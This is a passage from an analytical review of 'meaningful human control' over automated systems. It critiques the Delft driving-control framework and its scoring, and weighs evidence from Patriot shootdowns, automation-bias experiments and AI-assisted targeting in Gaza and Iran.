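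Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that they count the owner as part of the system, and that the system as a whole failed to respond to the colleague's illness. But the owner still seems responsible, which is awkward if responsibility requires control and control requires tracking. The example is less helpful for weapons used over a long period, because a commander cannot foresee everyone who might come near a radar in twelve hours. Wood accepts this and says that responsible use requires narrow limits on area and time. So in practice both sides would probably object to the flight over the town.

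The same question now arises for AI agents, software that carries out long series of actions on someone's behalf. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages and appointments an hour. There would be little point in having the agent if she approved every action, but she might discover harm too late if she reviewed only general patterns. They propose that she specify in advance the rules and values the agent should follow and when it must refer a matter to her, then revise these after inspecting the results.

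Baum and colleagues see this as a way to make the agent track her distant reasons, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. Human assistants learn such reasons through training and conversation, but she can't rely on an AI agent to learn them that way, so she has to state them. She then has to pay attention mainly before and after the agent acts, and in between only when one of her conditions applies.

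## Calvert and colleagues' framework for automated driving

Tracing requires at least one person who understands a system and knows they will have to answer for it. An engineer designing a car, or an official deciding whether to approve it, needs a way to find out whether such a person exists. Simeon Calvert and others at Delft began with an inventory of the parts of a car and the abilities of its driver. They later added a scoring table, a computer simulation and a set of principles for autonomous systems in general. The scores make awareness easier to check, but the group's rules for combining them let a car score well even if nobody has the awareness that tracing requires.

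### From commanders to drivers

The group first borrowed a definition from the weapons debate. In *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2018) took up the suggestion that drivers should have meaningful human control at all times. They listed three components, which were informed, conscious decisions, enough information about context and lawfulness, and proper training. These are close to Horowitz and Scharre's components, with a driver in place of a commander. But Horowitz and Scharre also wanted developers to design and test the weapon so that people could control it. The driving version omits this requirement, which leaves more of the burden on the driver.

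The definition fits driving badly. A commander decides to launch at an identifiable moment, whereas a driver acts continuously and mostly out of habit. The group soon adopted Jens Rasmussen's classification of human behaviour, in which people carry out well-practised skills without conscious attention. If control required constant conscious decisions, a good driver in an ordinary car would often lack it. Lawfulness is also a poor guide to what drivers need to know, because someone can know every traffic rule and still not know that the car might fail to detect a white lorry.

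By 2019 the group had switched to tracking and tracing. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) wrote that tracing requires someone, such as a driver or designer, who can "fully understand the real capabilities of the system" and willingly bear the moral consequences of its behaviour. This is stricter than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's version, which a person can meet by being in a position to understand. Heikoop and colleagues looked to behavioural science to determine how much understanding is needed, and started by counting the skills, rules and knowledge that drivers need at each SAE level.

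### An inventory of the driver and the car

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, start from the view that vehicles should not do things humans find unacceptable, even when no driver fully operates them. They divide automated driving into core components, mainly those of the vehicle and the driver. Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, use the same components and list those that matter in city traffic.

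| Category | Core components |
|---|---|
| Driver | State, such as stress or distraction; perception; thinking and deciding, including goals, reasons and moral understanding |
| Vehicle | Speedometer and similar sensors; cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors; information from other vehicles and the road; pedals, steering wheel and gears; automated driving software |
| Infrastructure | Road layout; junction design; road sensors; traffic lights |
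| Environment | Weather and other outside conditions |

The components form a chain of control. The driver and the software together control a partially automated car, while the software alone controls a fully automated one. An investigator can trace the chain back from the car's movements to the people who influenced them.

Suppose a level 2 car fails to brake for a white lorry. Perhaps the camera recorded the lorry but the software misread it, while the driver saw the lorry and expected the car to brake. An investigator can ask who tested the software with pale vehicles and a bright sky, and who told the driver about its limits. If nobody ran the test, authorities may need to change how they approve vehicles. If the manufacturer knew about the problem and the driver did not, the remedy may be a change to driver training or the dashboard display.

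Calvert and colleagues intend the framework for manufacturers, software developers, component designers and the authorities that license vehicles and drivers. They give four examples of its use and make recommendations on vehicle design, driver training, vehicle approval and the transfer of control between human and machine.

An inventory can show where somebody's knowledge matters, but not whether that person knows enough. For this, the group needed a measure.

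### The evaluation cascade

In their review of the Delft project's results, Santoni de Sio and colleagues (2022) describe a scoring method that they credit to the 2019 framework. An assessor, typically a policymaker or engineer, scores each person involved with the system on four aspects. The scale has six points, presumably 0 to 5, since the published results are out of 5. The worked example is a dual-mode car, which either a human or the software can drive.

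| Aspect | What the assessor judges | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| A. Operational control | Whether anyone or anything is operating the vehicle | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | Whether a human is involved, and where | 4 |
| C. Understanding and use | Whether the person can understand and use the system | 2 |
| D. Moral responsibility | Whether the person can understand their moral responsibility for it | 2 |

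Only the highest score for each aspect counts, on the reasoning that if one person performs perfectly on an aspect, the other people's shortcomings matter less. The assessor then works down the table, never letting a result exceed the one above it. The result is 5 for A, 4 for B (the lower of 5 and 4) and 2 for C (the lower of 4 and 2). It remains 2 for D, and this last result is the car's final score, 2 out of 5.

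The whole procedure comes down to one formula:

final score = the lowest of (highest A, highest B, highest C, highest D)

The order of the aspects therefore doesn't affect the final score, but it helps the assessor see where control becomes inadequate. In the dual-mode car, this happens at C, because the car is under operational control and a human is involved, but nobody understands well enough how the system works in practice. The result for D then cannot be higher than 2. If the published 2 for D is the result after this cap, the people involved may have understood their responsibility well enough to merit a higher score.

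Santoni de Sio and colleagues appear to assign the scores of 5 and 4 to the car's automated control system, although their rule is to use the highest score among the humans. This may be harmless for operational control, since tracing does not require a person to steer, but it is harder to see how software could supply human involvement.

Taking the lower of two scores also assumes that they are comparable, but it is unclear what would make a 3 for moral awareness equal to a 3 for operating the brakes. Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept that the scoring is subjective. They describe the table as a compressed version of the idea and say users can refine it. Two assessors might score the same driver differently, and one worked case cannot show how often they would agree.

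The cascade also covers only part of decisional awareness. Aspects C and D concern what people can understand, not what they are attending to at the time, so a driver who knows the car perfectly could score 5 for C while looking at a phone.

### When one person knows and another is responsible

Using the highest score for each aspect creates a more serious problem, because the scores can come from different people. For example, a car's driver might accept responsibility for any crash but have little idea what the car can do, while one of its engineers might know the car thoroughly but think that only the driver is responsible.

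| Invented scores | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Engineer | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Result after the cap | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The car scores 4 out of 5, although neither person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. This is the same responsibility gap as in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of the programmers and commanders.

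An assessor could fix this by taking the lower of C and D for each person and then using the highest result. The driver and the engineer would each get 1, so the car could score no more than 1. The published cascade never gives a lower score than this stricter rule, and it can give a much higher one when understanding and responsibility belong to different people. The dual-mode car's low score still holds because the stricter rule would give it 2 or less. A high score is less trustworthy until the assessor has checked whose scores went into it.

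The group may have intended the stricter reading. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe C and D as abilities of the same person, and Heikoop and colleagues had said that one person must have both. But the rule for combining the scores does not require C and D to belong to the same person.

The engineer's knowledge is no use to a driver who never receives it, even if someone defends the rule by treating the two as a team. Horowitz and Scharre let a pilot rely on the lawyers who approved a target, but those lawyers pass on their conclusion before the pilot takes off. The manufacturer could train the driver, which would raise the driver's score for C. Or the engineer could accept responsibility for designing a car that does not depend on the driver's understanding, which would raise the engineer's score for D. Either change would improve the car's score under the stricter rule, whereas under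 the published rule the car would already have scored well without them.

### A simulated car learns to overtake

Calvert and Mecacci turned tracking and tracing into formulas that a car could use while driving. In their simulation, a level 4 car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-way city street. The cyclist rides at 4 metres per second and weaves partly at random. The car's target speed is 12 metres per second, and it has to decide when to pass. The simulation runs 200 encounters of up to a minute each, and the car adjusts its behaviour as it goes.

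The program calculates the degree of meaningful human control as follows:

- control = tracking + tracing
- tracking = safety + short journey time
- tracing = knowledge × capacity

Safety represents a general human wish not to cause an accident or make anyone feel unsafe. Its score should rise with the car's distance from the cyclist and the centre line, and fall with its speed. Journey time represents the driver's wish to arrive quickly, and its score falls the longer the car takes to pass. Knowledge starts at 0.4 and rises towards 1 as the car gains experience. Capacity depends on how often the cyclist has moved into the car's path while being overtaken, which Calvert and Mecacci call a bad experience.

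The car overtakes when 2 × knowledge × capacity × safety is greater than the journey-time score. The 2 only balances the scales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowledge is 0.8 and capacity is 0.9. If the journey-time score is 0.72, the car needs a safety score above 0.5 to overtake. If the journey-time score drops to 0.43 while the car waits, a safety score of about 0.3 is enough. The car accepts more risk to the cyclist as the delay grows. Many human drivers do the same, but whether a car should is the kind of question the theory of tracking leaves to society. The formula has no separate term for the preferences of the cyclist, who might well want the car to wait.

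With practice, the car had fewer bad experiences, overtook sooner and achieved a higher control score. Calvert and Mecacci conclude that the demonstration shows that their approach is valid. But some of the increase was automatic, because the knowledge score rises with every encounter, even a bad one. The capacity score is also lenient, since a car that has had a bad experience in half its attempts still gets 0.5 with the published settings.

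The safety formula as printed also has a problem. With distances in metres, speeds in metres per second and the published settings, it gives a score of zero at every gap in the scenario, so the car would never overtake. The simulation presumably used other units or a different scaling.

Once the car starts to overtake, it continues even if the cyclist swerves towards it. Calvert and Mecacci note that this would end in a collision without compensating action. The swerve is a strong reason to brake, and whatever its score, a system that cannot respond to the swerve fails to track that reason.

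The treatment of tracing departs even further from the theory. Calvert and Mecacci assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their role, so they leave moral awareness out of the calculation. That removes one of the two aspects on which the dual-mode car did badly and leaves only the knowledge and capacity of "the vehicle/driver". In a level 4 car the software gains the experience, so the tracing score can rise even though no human has learned anything.

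Adding the scores for tracking and tracing also lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A car that scores 1 for tracking and 0 for tracing gets the same total as a car that scores 0.5 for each. In the original account both conditions are necessary, and in the cascade a weak score limits the total. Calvert and Mecacci acknowledge that adding the two with equal weights was arbitrary and that they had no evidence for or against it. They do multiply knowledge by capacity because, they argue, neither is relevant without the other. The same argument seems to apply to tracking and tracing.

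Calvert and colleagues also acknowledge that they set many values by assumption, adjusted them to keep the model stable, and left out law and social norms as too complex. They did not compare their method with another because they did not consider such a comparison valid. The simulation shows that a programmer can turn some human reasons into numbers and have a car optimise them, but it does not show that a higher number means people have more control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in the wider project, which relied mostly on desk research and simulations, with limited feedback from real roads.

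### Near and distant updating

The simulated car improves only by practising, but people can also change a car from outside. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023) add this to the framework in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*. They extend the scale of near and distant reasons to a wider traffic system and describe how manufacturers and governments can influence it. They distinguish "implicit proximal updating", or learning close to the driving itself, from "explicit distal updating", in which someone further away decides to make a change. Calvert later explained how both kinds of updating could improve the human as well as the machine.

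| Kind of updating | How the driver improves | How the car improves |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Gains experience with the car | Its software learns from past events |
| Distant | Takes a training course | Receives a software update from the manufacturer |

This lets people maintain awareness over the life of a car instead of checking it only once. For example, a regulator that sees drivers misunderstanding a feature could order the manufacturer to change it. *The role of Meaningful Human Control in the design and regulation*, the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF's simplified version of the chapter, therefore discusses how manufacturers, road authorities and regulators can work together.

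But updating can also reduce awareness. After hundreds of uneventful trips, a driver may conclude that the car never needs help, which is wrong if it still cannot detect some lorries. A software update may make the car safer on average but leave the driver with an outdated idea of how it behaves. In *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) describe a workshop where the 11 experts wanted certification to cover software updates as well as the hardware.

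Calvert, Johnsen and George give an aviation example of what can go wrong. Two Boeing Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The causes included faulty sensors and a new automatic control system that was poorly designed and tested. The pilots did not understand the system or even know it was on board. In the framework's terms, somebody had made a distant change to the machine without making the matching change to the human.

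Their best evidence that distant influence can work also comes from aviation. They report about one accident per million flights for crewed aircraft, and credit this partly to gradual automation, close work with users, systematic training and the reporting of every incident. Unmanned aircraft developed largely outside that industry, and studies have found that their accident rate is roughly 100 times that of piloted general aviation. Calvert and his co-authors mainly blame poor control systems and displays. The comparison supports paying attention to the human operator, but it cannot isolate the effect of meaningful human control because the two kinds of aircraft differ in many other ways.

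Their evidence from shipping includes a review of 100 accidents, which concluded that autonomous ships would probably have run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would have had worse consequences with no crew to deal with them. Better automation can therefore prevent many emergencies but leave people less able to handle those that still happen, and assessing only average performance would miss this.

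The chapter applies the framework to three recent cases from practice. These illustrate how designers and regulators might use it, but they do not compare cars developed with and without it.

### Principles for other autonomous systems

In 2025 Calvert extended the approach beyond cars. He reviewed work on defence, driving and healthcare, compared meaningful human control with five related ideas, and derived nine principles.

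| Principle | What it asks people to do |
|---|---|
| Near and distant control | Consider designers, regulators and society as well as the operator |
| Tracing | Identify someone with the knowledge and ability to act, who understands their moral role |
| Tracking | Make the system respond to human reasons |
| Whole system | Include all the subsystems and how they interact |
| Design and evaluation | Use the concept to build a system and to check it in operation |
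| Updating | Improve the machine and the people after evaluation |
| Broad involvement | Let the relevant groups contribute to design and evaluation |
| Joint control | Make clear what the human and the machine each do |
| Redundancy | Provide backups in case something fails |

Calvert says that redundancy was not previously part of the theory. It is connected to awareness because he allows the user to back up the machine, which a driver can do only if they notice the failure and can respond in time.

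Calvert arranges the people and organisations in three layers. The user and the machine are in the middle, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers, the people who train users, and the immediate surroundings. Government, regulators and society form the outer layer. The layers address a weakness Calvert sees in Kwik's 2022 framework for autonomous weapons, which concentrates on the operator and leaves out other people who influence the weapon.

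The layers help an assessor decide whom to ask about a system, but they don't determine how much those people must know. Calvert leaves such details to specialists in each field. In his example of software that diagnoses patients, a hospital might require a doctor to approve each diagnosis before treatment, and have the software alert the doctor when its confidence is low. The hospital would also have to specify whether the doctor, the hospital or the supplier is ultimately responsible. This arrangement resembles level 3 on Sharkey's scale, which Sharkey rejected for weapons because of automation bias. Calvert's principles give reasons to worry about automation bias, but no test of whether a particular doctor is really exercising judgment.

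Updating also works better for cars than for some weapons. A manufacturer can correct a fault across a fleet of cars after the first few near misses. Nobody can recall or correct the radar-seeking munition in flight, so if it strikes beside a hospital, any lesson comes too late for the people there. Even with cars, learning from bad experiences is acceptable only if the early ones happen in simulation or somebody prevents the collision.

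Calvert drew the framework's principles from his own synthesis of the literature. He consulted six experts about which related ideas to include, but collected no data for the paper. He verifies the framework against the same principles he used to build it, which can show that it is consistent but not that it makes any system safer or easier to control. He also finds tracking harder to capture than tracing, because whether a machine responds to human reasons depends on the details of its design. His claim that the foundations of meaningful human control are "now firmly established" is therefore much stronger than the evidence in the paper. He is more cautious about the framework itself, which he offers as guidance that people should not follow blindly.

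The group has consistently treated control as a matter of degree. Calvert and Mecacci argue that control can never be complete, because people's values and reasons nearly always conflict to some extent, and that scores make most sense as comparisons. Suryana's Delft thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, which Calvert helped to supervise, includes the proposition that nobody will ever hear a system described as fully under meaningful human control. Comparative scores suit a designer who wants to know whether a new display has improved drivers' understanding. But an authority that approves cars or licenses drivers has to say yes or no, and comparing two cars does not show whether either is good enough.

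## Can people who operate weapons be as aware as these views require?

The best-documented case of people trying to supervise an automatic weapon is the Patriot, the American air defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft early in the 2003 Iraq war. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, then led the US Army's efforts to make crews more vigilant. He concluded that the army had relied on a kind of attention that people cannot sustain.

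### What the Patriot crews saw

As Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Patriot missile system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. In both modes, the crew works from radar tracks that the computer has already classified.

In the first shootdown, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both airmen. A British military inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, and that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited.

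Commanders then wanted another check before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby while keeping the system in automatic mode. Some days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

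In both cases the screen showed a missile, so watching it more closely would not have been enough. The crews needed a reason to doubt the display and time to act on that doubt. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley attributes the panic to crews trying to rebuild situation awareness from almost nothing. People are poor at staying alert while nothing happens, and they are slower to notice a problem and respond when they have been watching a machine than when they have been doing the task themselves.

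Poor training had made this worse. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the army cut training and used less experienced crews. It drilled crews by rote and encouraged them to trust the system without question. American rules required "positive human control" of such weapons but never clearly defined it, and in practice a "warm body" at the controls could satisfy them. Hawley says that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. He had warned the army about these problems in a 1992 paper, and one of the investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

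The army has since taught crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training substantially longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley was no longer sure what adequate training for this job would be, and called reliable supervision of a complex automated system "an unreasonable performance expectation" in many respects. His account is largely personal and concerns one weapon. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) uses the same shootdowns to argue that flawed software development contributes to military accidents, which suggests that better training would have removed only part of the problem.

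### Experiments on trusting a machine's advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. An operator therefore needs to know when to trust the machine, because general suspicion of it can be as deadly as too much trust.

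People's knowledge of AI seems to affect how much they rely on it, but knowing more does not always help at first. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then let them change their answers after receiving advice from a supposed AI or human analyst. Those with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. This suggests that a brief introduction to AI could leave an operator overconfident. But only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so it provides little evidence about experts.

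In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, took the same test, which gave each person seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in untimed practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
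| Counted as rejecting the AI's correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they learned that the adviser had been extensively tested. It made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. A sensible operator would behave in roughly the same way.

The public did barely better than chance at identifying aircraft during practice, so the cadets may have resisted bad advice partly because they were better at the task. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this and still found a large gap. They estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 percent of the time and members of the public 18.2 percent. They cannot show that military training caused the difference, and they surveyed the two groups three years apart. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military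 right now".

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The cadets' percentages come from 516 rounds, which is close to the number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so the 516 may include rounds in which cadets already agreed with the AI. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice, and the 44 percent would greatly exaggerate how often cadets distrusted the AI.

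For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a more realistic targeting display, a replica of a military decision aid, and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when human analysts had supplied the intelligence than when the software had, especially when many civilians were likely to be harmed. More detailed information closed this gap. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but asks readers to treat a single study with caution.

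These results count against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But an officer who trusts a colleague slightly more than a computer may still fail to check either. The researchers also report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. However, greater willingness to approve strikes is an improvement only if the recommendations are good.

Soldiers may also ignore the machine when they can see the scene for themselves. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 Australian cadets to watch video clips and decide whether to fire a remote gun at an approaching person. Some clips had correct labels of the kind an AI would add, some had incorrect labels, and the rest had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference. In one set of clips, cadets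 made many more mistakes when the person carried a camera, and so posed no threat, than when the person carried a rifle. Even a correct label did not reliably stop cadets from shooting the person with the camera. The cadets knew that the labels might be wrong, and 81 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

There is less evidence on time pressure. In a medical experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure did not make people follow an AI's mistakes more often, but it made the results worse when they did. Reliable systems may also lead to errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A crew that has seen a system succeed many times has good reason to trust it, but may be poorly prepared when it fails.

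### Gaza and the 20-second review

A Patriot in automatic mode attacks unless someone stops it. Most targeting software that armed forces now use only recommends targets, and someone must approve an attack. Such software is not an autonomous weapon, but a person who sees only what it selects and has no time to look further may know little more than the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

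In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, based on interviews with intelligence officers, that the Israeli military's Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. A reader of Schneier's post noted that *Black Box Warfare* repeats these reports, although its participants were wary of the software.

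The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said the military's rules required analysts to examine every target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, similarly says that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that reviews lasted only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

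The military's statement and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, because the statement describes the rules and the officers described what they did. To settle the matter, outsiders would need records of how long each review took. Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, a commander who chooses a confidence level is judging what rate of error is acceptable. The commander learns nothing about a particular man on the list by making that choice, so somebody else still has to check whether he is a militant and who is with him.

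The experiment and the officers' accounts do not necessarily conflict either. Study participants have a few scenarios to consider and know that researchers are watching them. An officer in a long war may have hundreds of names to consider, superiors who want more targets, and weeks of experience in which approving names seemed to cause the officer no problems.

### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps staff plan strikes. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an American unit with 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A smaller staff also means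 fewer people who might notice a mistake.

Maven recommends and ranks targets, but American policy still requires people to select them, and those people need to check its recommendations. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon figures published in 2024. Maven correctly identified about 60 percent of objects overall and fewer than 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84 percent overall. These figures predate the version used in Iran, so they are weak evidence of how well it performed there.

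On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings. According to an article in Defense One (2026), a preliminary investigation found that the building had belonged to the neighbouring military base until it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The article concludes that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate each step.

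In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), sources blame people for the strike. They say the base was probably on a target list that American forces had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but without comparing old and new satellite photographs, they had little reason to suspect a school. However, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

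These accounts disagree about how much AI was to blame, but in each, the people who approved the strike lacked a fact that others had. Such mistakes can happen without AI. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up these errors. AI might also catch some errors, for example by comparing satellite photographs or checking a target against public maps. US Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026).

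Maven also uses language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to summarise documents. This creates a problem that the experiments with aircraft and video labels did not test. A cadet can compare a label with the picture, but an officer reading a summary can't see what it leaves out. In a case like Minab, the summary might omit the one sentence that mentions a school.

### Schwarz's argument about moral agency

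The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Artificial Intelligence, and the Problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2021) that meaningful control requires a moral agent, someone who can recognise a moral decision, think about it and take responsibility for it. She thinks that working with AI weapons gradually weakens these abilities, and that better information would not solve the problem.

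Speed is part of the reason, because deliberation takes time and the technology exists largely to save time. The interface also presents people as data points or patterns to sort, which makes the operator's task look technical. The machine's output seems objective, so a person who hesitates looks like the weak part of the system. An operator who has adapted to all this may approve every attack without experiencing any of them as a moral choice. Putting a human in the loop would then not restore control, because working with the system has changed the operator.

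CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* similarly warns that judgment may become merely procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Shereshevsky adds that speed can be harmful even if every target is lawful. Human analysts might find 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 in a day. Armed forces once left many lawful targets alone, partly because they could not find or attack them all, and faster targeting would remove that limit.

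The main reply is that armed forces can change the conditions Schwarz describes. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use cases involving Tesla, airliners and air defence to argue that training, design and procedures can reduce automation bias. The West Point results are consistent with this, and the Israeli results suggest that a more informative display changes how people evaluate a recommendation. Neither set of results fits a strong version of Schwarz's claim, that contact with such a system is enough to make people defer to it. But both experiments were brief and no lives were at stake, so they can't show what happens to someone who does this work every day for months.

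Slower procedures would address the problem of speed most directly, but they can be difficult to use, as they were with Patriot. Putting the launchers on standby gave commanders a chance to reconsider, but one misunderstood order removed that chance. The Air Force then required its own approval for every Patriot shot. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get approval.

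A military base that has been on a list for years does not pose this problem. Planners could have taken another day to compare photographs of Minab, and the base would still have been there. The case for slowing down is strongest for fixed targets, where delay does little harm. Armed forces may resist slowing down even for these targets, because they want the whole campaign to move fast. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the war, praised AI for helping leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react".

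### What the evidence means for each view

Hawley's findings suggest that nobody who has to supervise an automatic weapon for long periods can meet ICRAC's standard of full awareness. ICRAC could reply that this is a reason to forbid such weapons. But it allowed a possible exception for defensive systems partly because people watch them constantly, a task Hawley says people do badly. The exception therefore has to rest mainly on the other conditions, such as uncluttered surroundings and little risk to civilians.

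The same findings weaken Horowitz and Scharre's claim that the supervisors of automatic defences have enough control. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready did not have in mind what his order would do, so he did not meet their first requirement, that the decision be informed. The findings give more support to their requirement for training, because the cadets responded to evidence of how well the adviser had been tested. That requirement would be more useful if anyone could say how much training is enough for a job like that of a Patriot crew.

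The Minab case is awkward for the view that control lies in planning. A building on a known base is the kind of target planners handle best, and they apparently had years to study this one. The planning view can explain what went wrong, since Roorda requires the decision-maker to know how accurate the intelligence is. But several reviews can make everyone confident of a fact that nobody has recently checked.

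The Delft account of tracking explains Minab well. There was a decisive reason not to attack, and the databases, analysts and commanders together failed to respond to it. More attention at the moment of launch would have helped only if it had revealed that reason. The Patriot shootdowns are a bigger problem for the tracing condition, which is met if someone is in a position to understand the system. The army had known of Hawley's warning for 11 years and was certainly in that position. The shootdowns therefore favour the stricter version of the condition, which requires someone to actually understand the system.

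In his framework, Calvert expects operators to improve as they gain experience, but experience improves awareness only if it includes failures. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 made the army less careful, and accurate aids can make people worse at catching errors. Because good systems seldom fail, trainers have to stage failures.

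## Can drivers and remote supervisors be as aware as these views require?

An army can select its Patriot crews, drill them and stage failures for them to catch. But anyone with a driving licence can supervise a car that steers itself, and licensing tests still concentrate on handling an ordinary car. Drivers seem to find supervision about as hard as Patriot crews do. They tend to pay less attention the more they trust the car, and they may have to refocus within seconds. Companies that run driverless vehicles have mostly stopped asking anyone to watch the road, and instead employ office staff to answer the vehicles' requests for help.

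### What a new driver has to be able to do

In 2019 Heikoop and colleagues tried to count what a newly licensed European driver must be able to do. They used Rasmussen's three kinds of behaviour and looked for a published list of each:

- Skills are well-practised actions such as steering. A European working group's guide to assessing driving tests contained 128.
- Rules are procedures people consciously recall, such as which side of the road to drive on. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic contained 254 that concern drivers.
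- Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, such as when the car turns more sharply than the driver intended. No list existed, so they compiled 65 examples from material on advanced driving courses.

They then estimated how many of these a driver would need at each SAE level.

| Level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
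| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |
| 4 | 0–40 | 29–51 | Unknown, perhaps 0 |
| 5 | 0–39 | 0–29 | Perhaps 0 |

A level 2 car relieves the driver of only 14 skills and 4 rules, but adds 16 kinds of knowledge-based behaviour. The driver has to understand which tasks the car is doing, work with it, and judge when it is safe to do something else. Heikoop and colleagues also point out that the simpler systems take over tasks most drivers already do well, such as accelerating and braking, and leave the harder manoeuvres to the driver.

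The ranges at level 3 are wide because the features can differ so much. Someone whose car drives itself only in traffic jams still needs every skill a level 2 driver needs. If the feature worked almost everywhere, 43 skills might be enough, mostly checks before the trip, such as looking at the tyres, oil and lights. But the person is still the fallback, so a request to take over could call for all 128 skills at once. By then, some skills may have faded so much that the driver has to think through actions that were once automatic. Drivers could prevent this by practising regularly, but that would defeat the purpose of the automation. Heikoop and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to rely on the driver as a fallback, and suggest that designers or control room staff might be better placed to meet the tracing condition.

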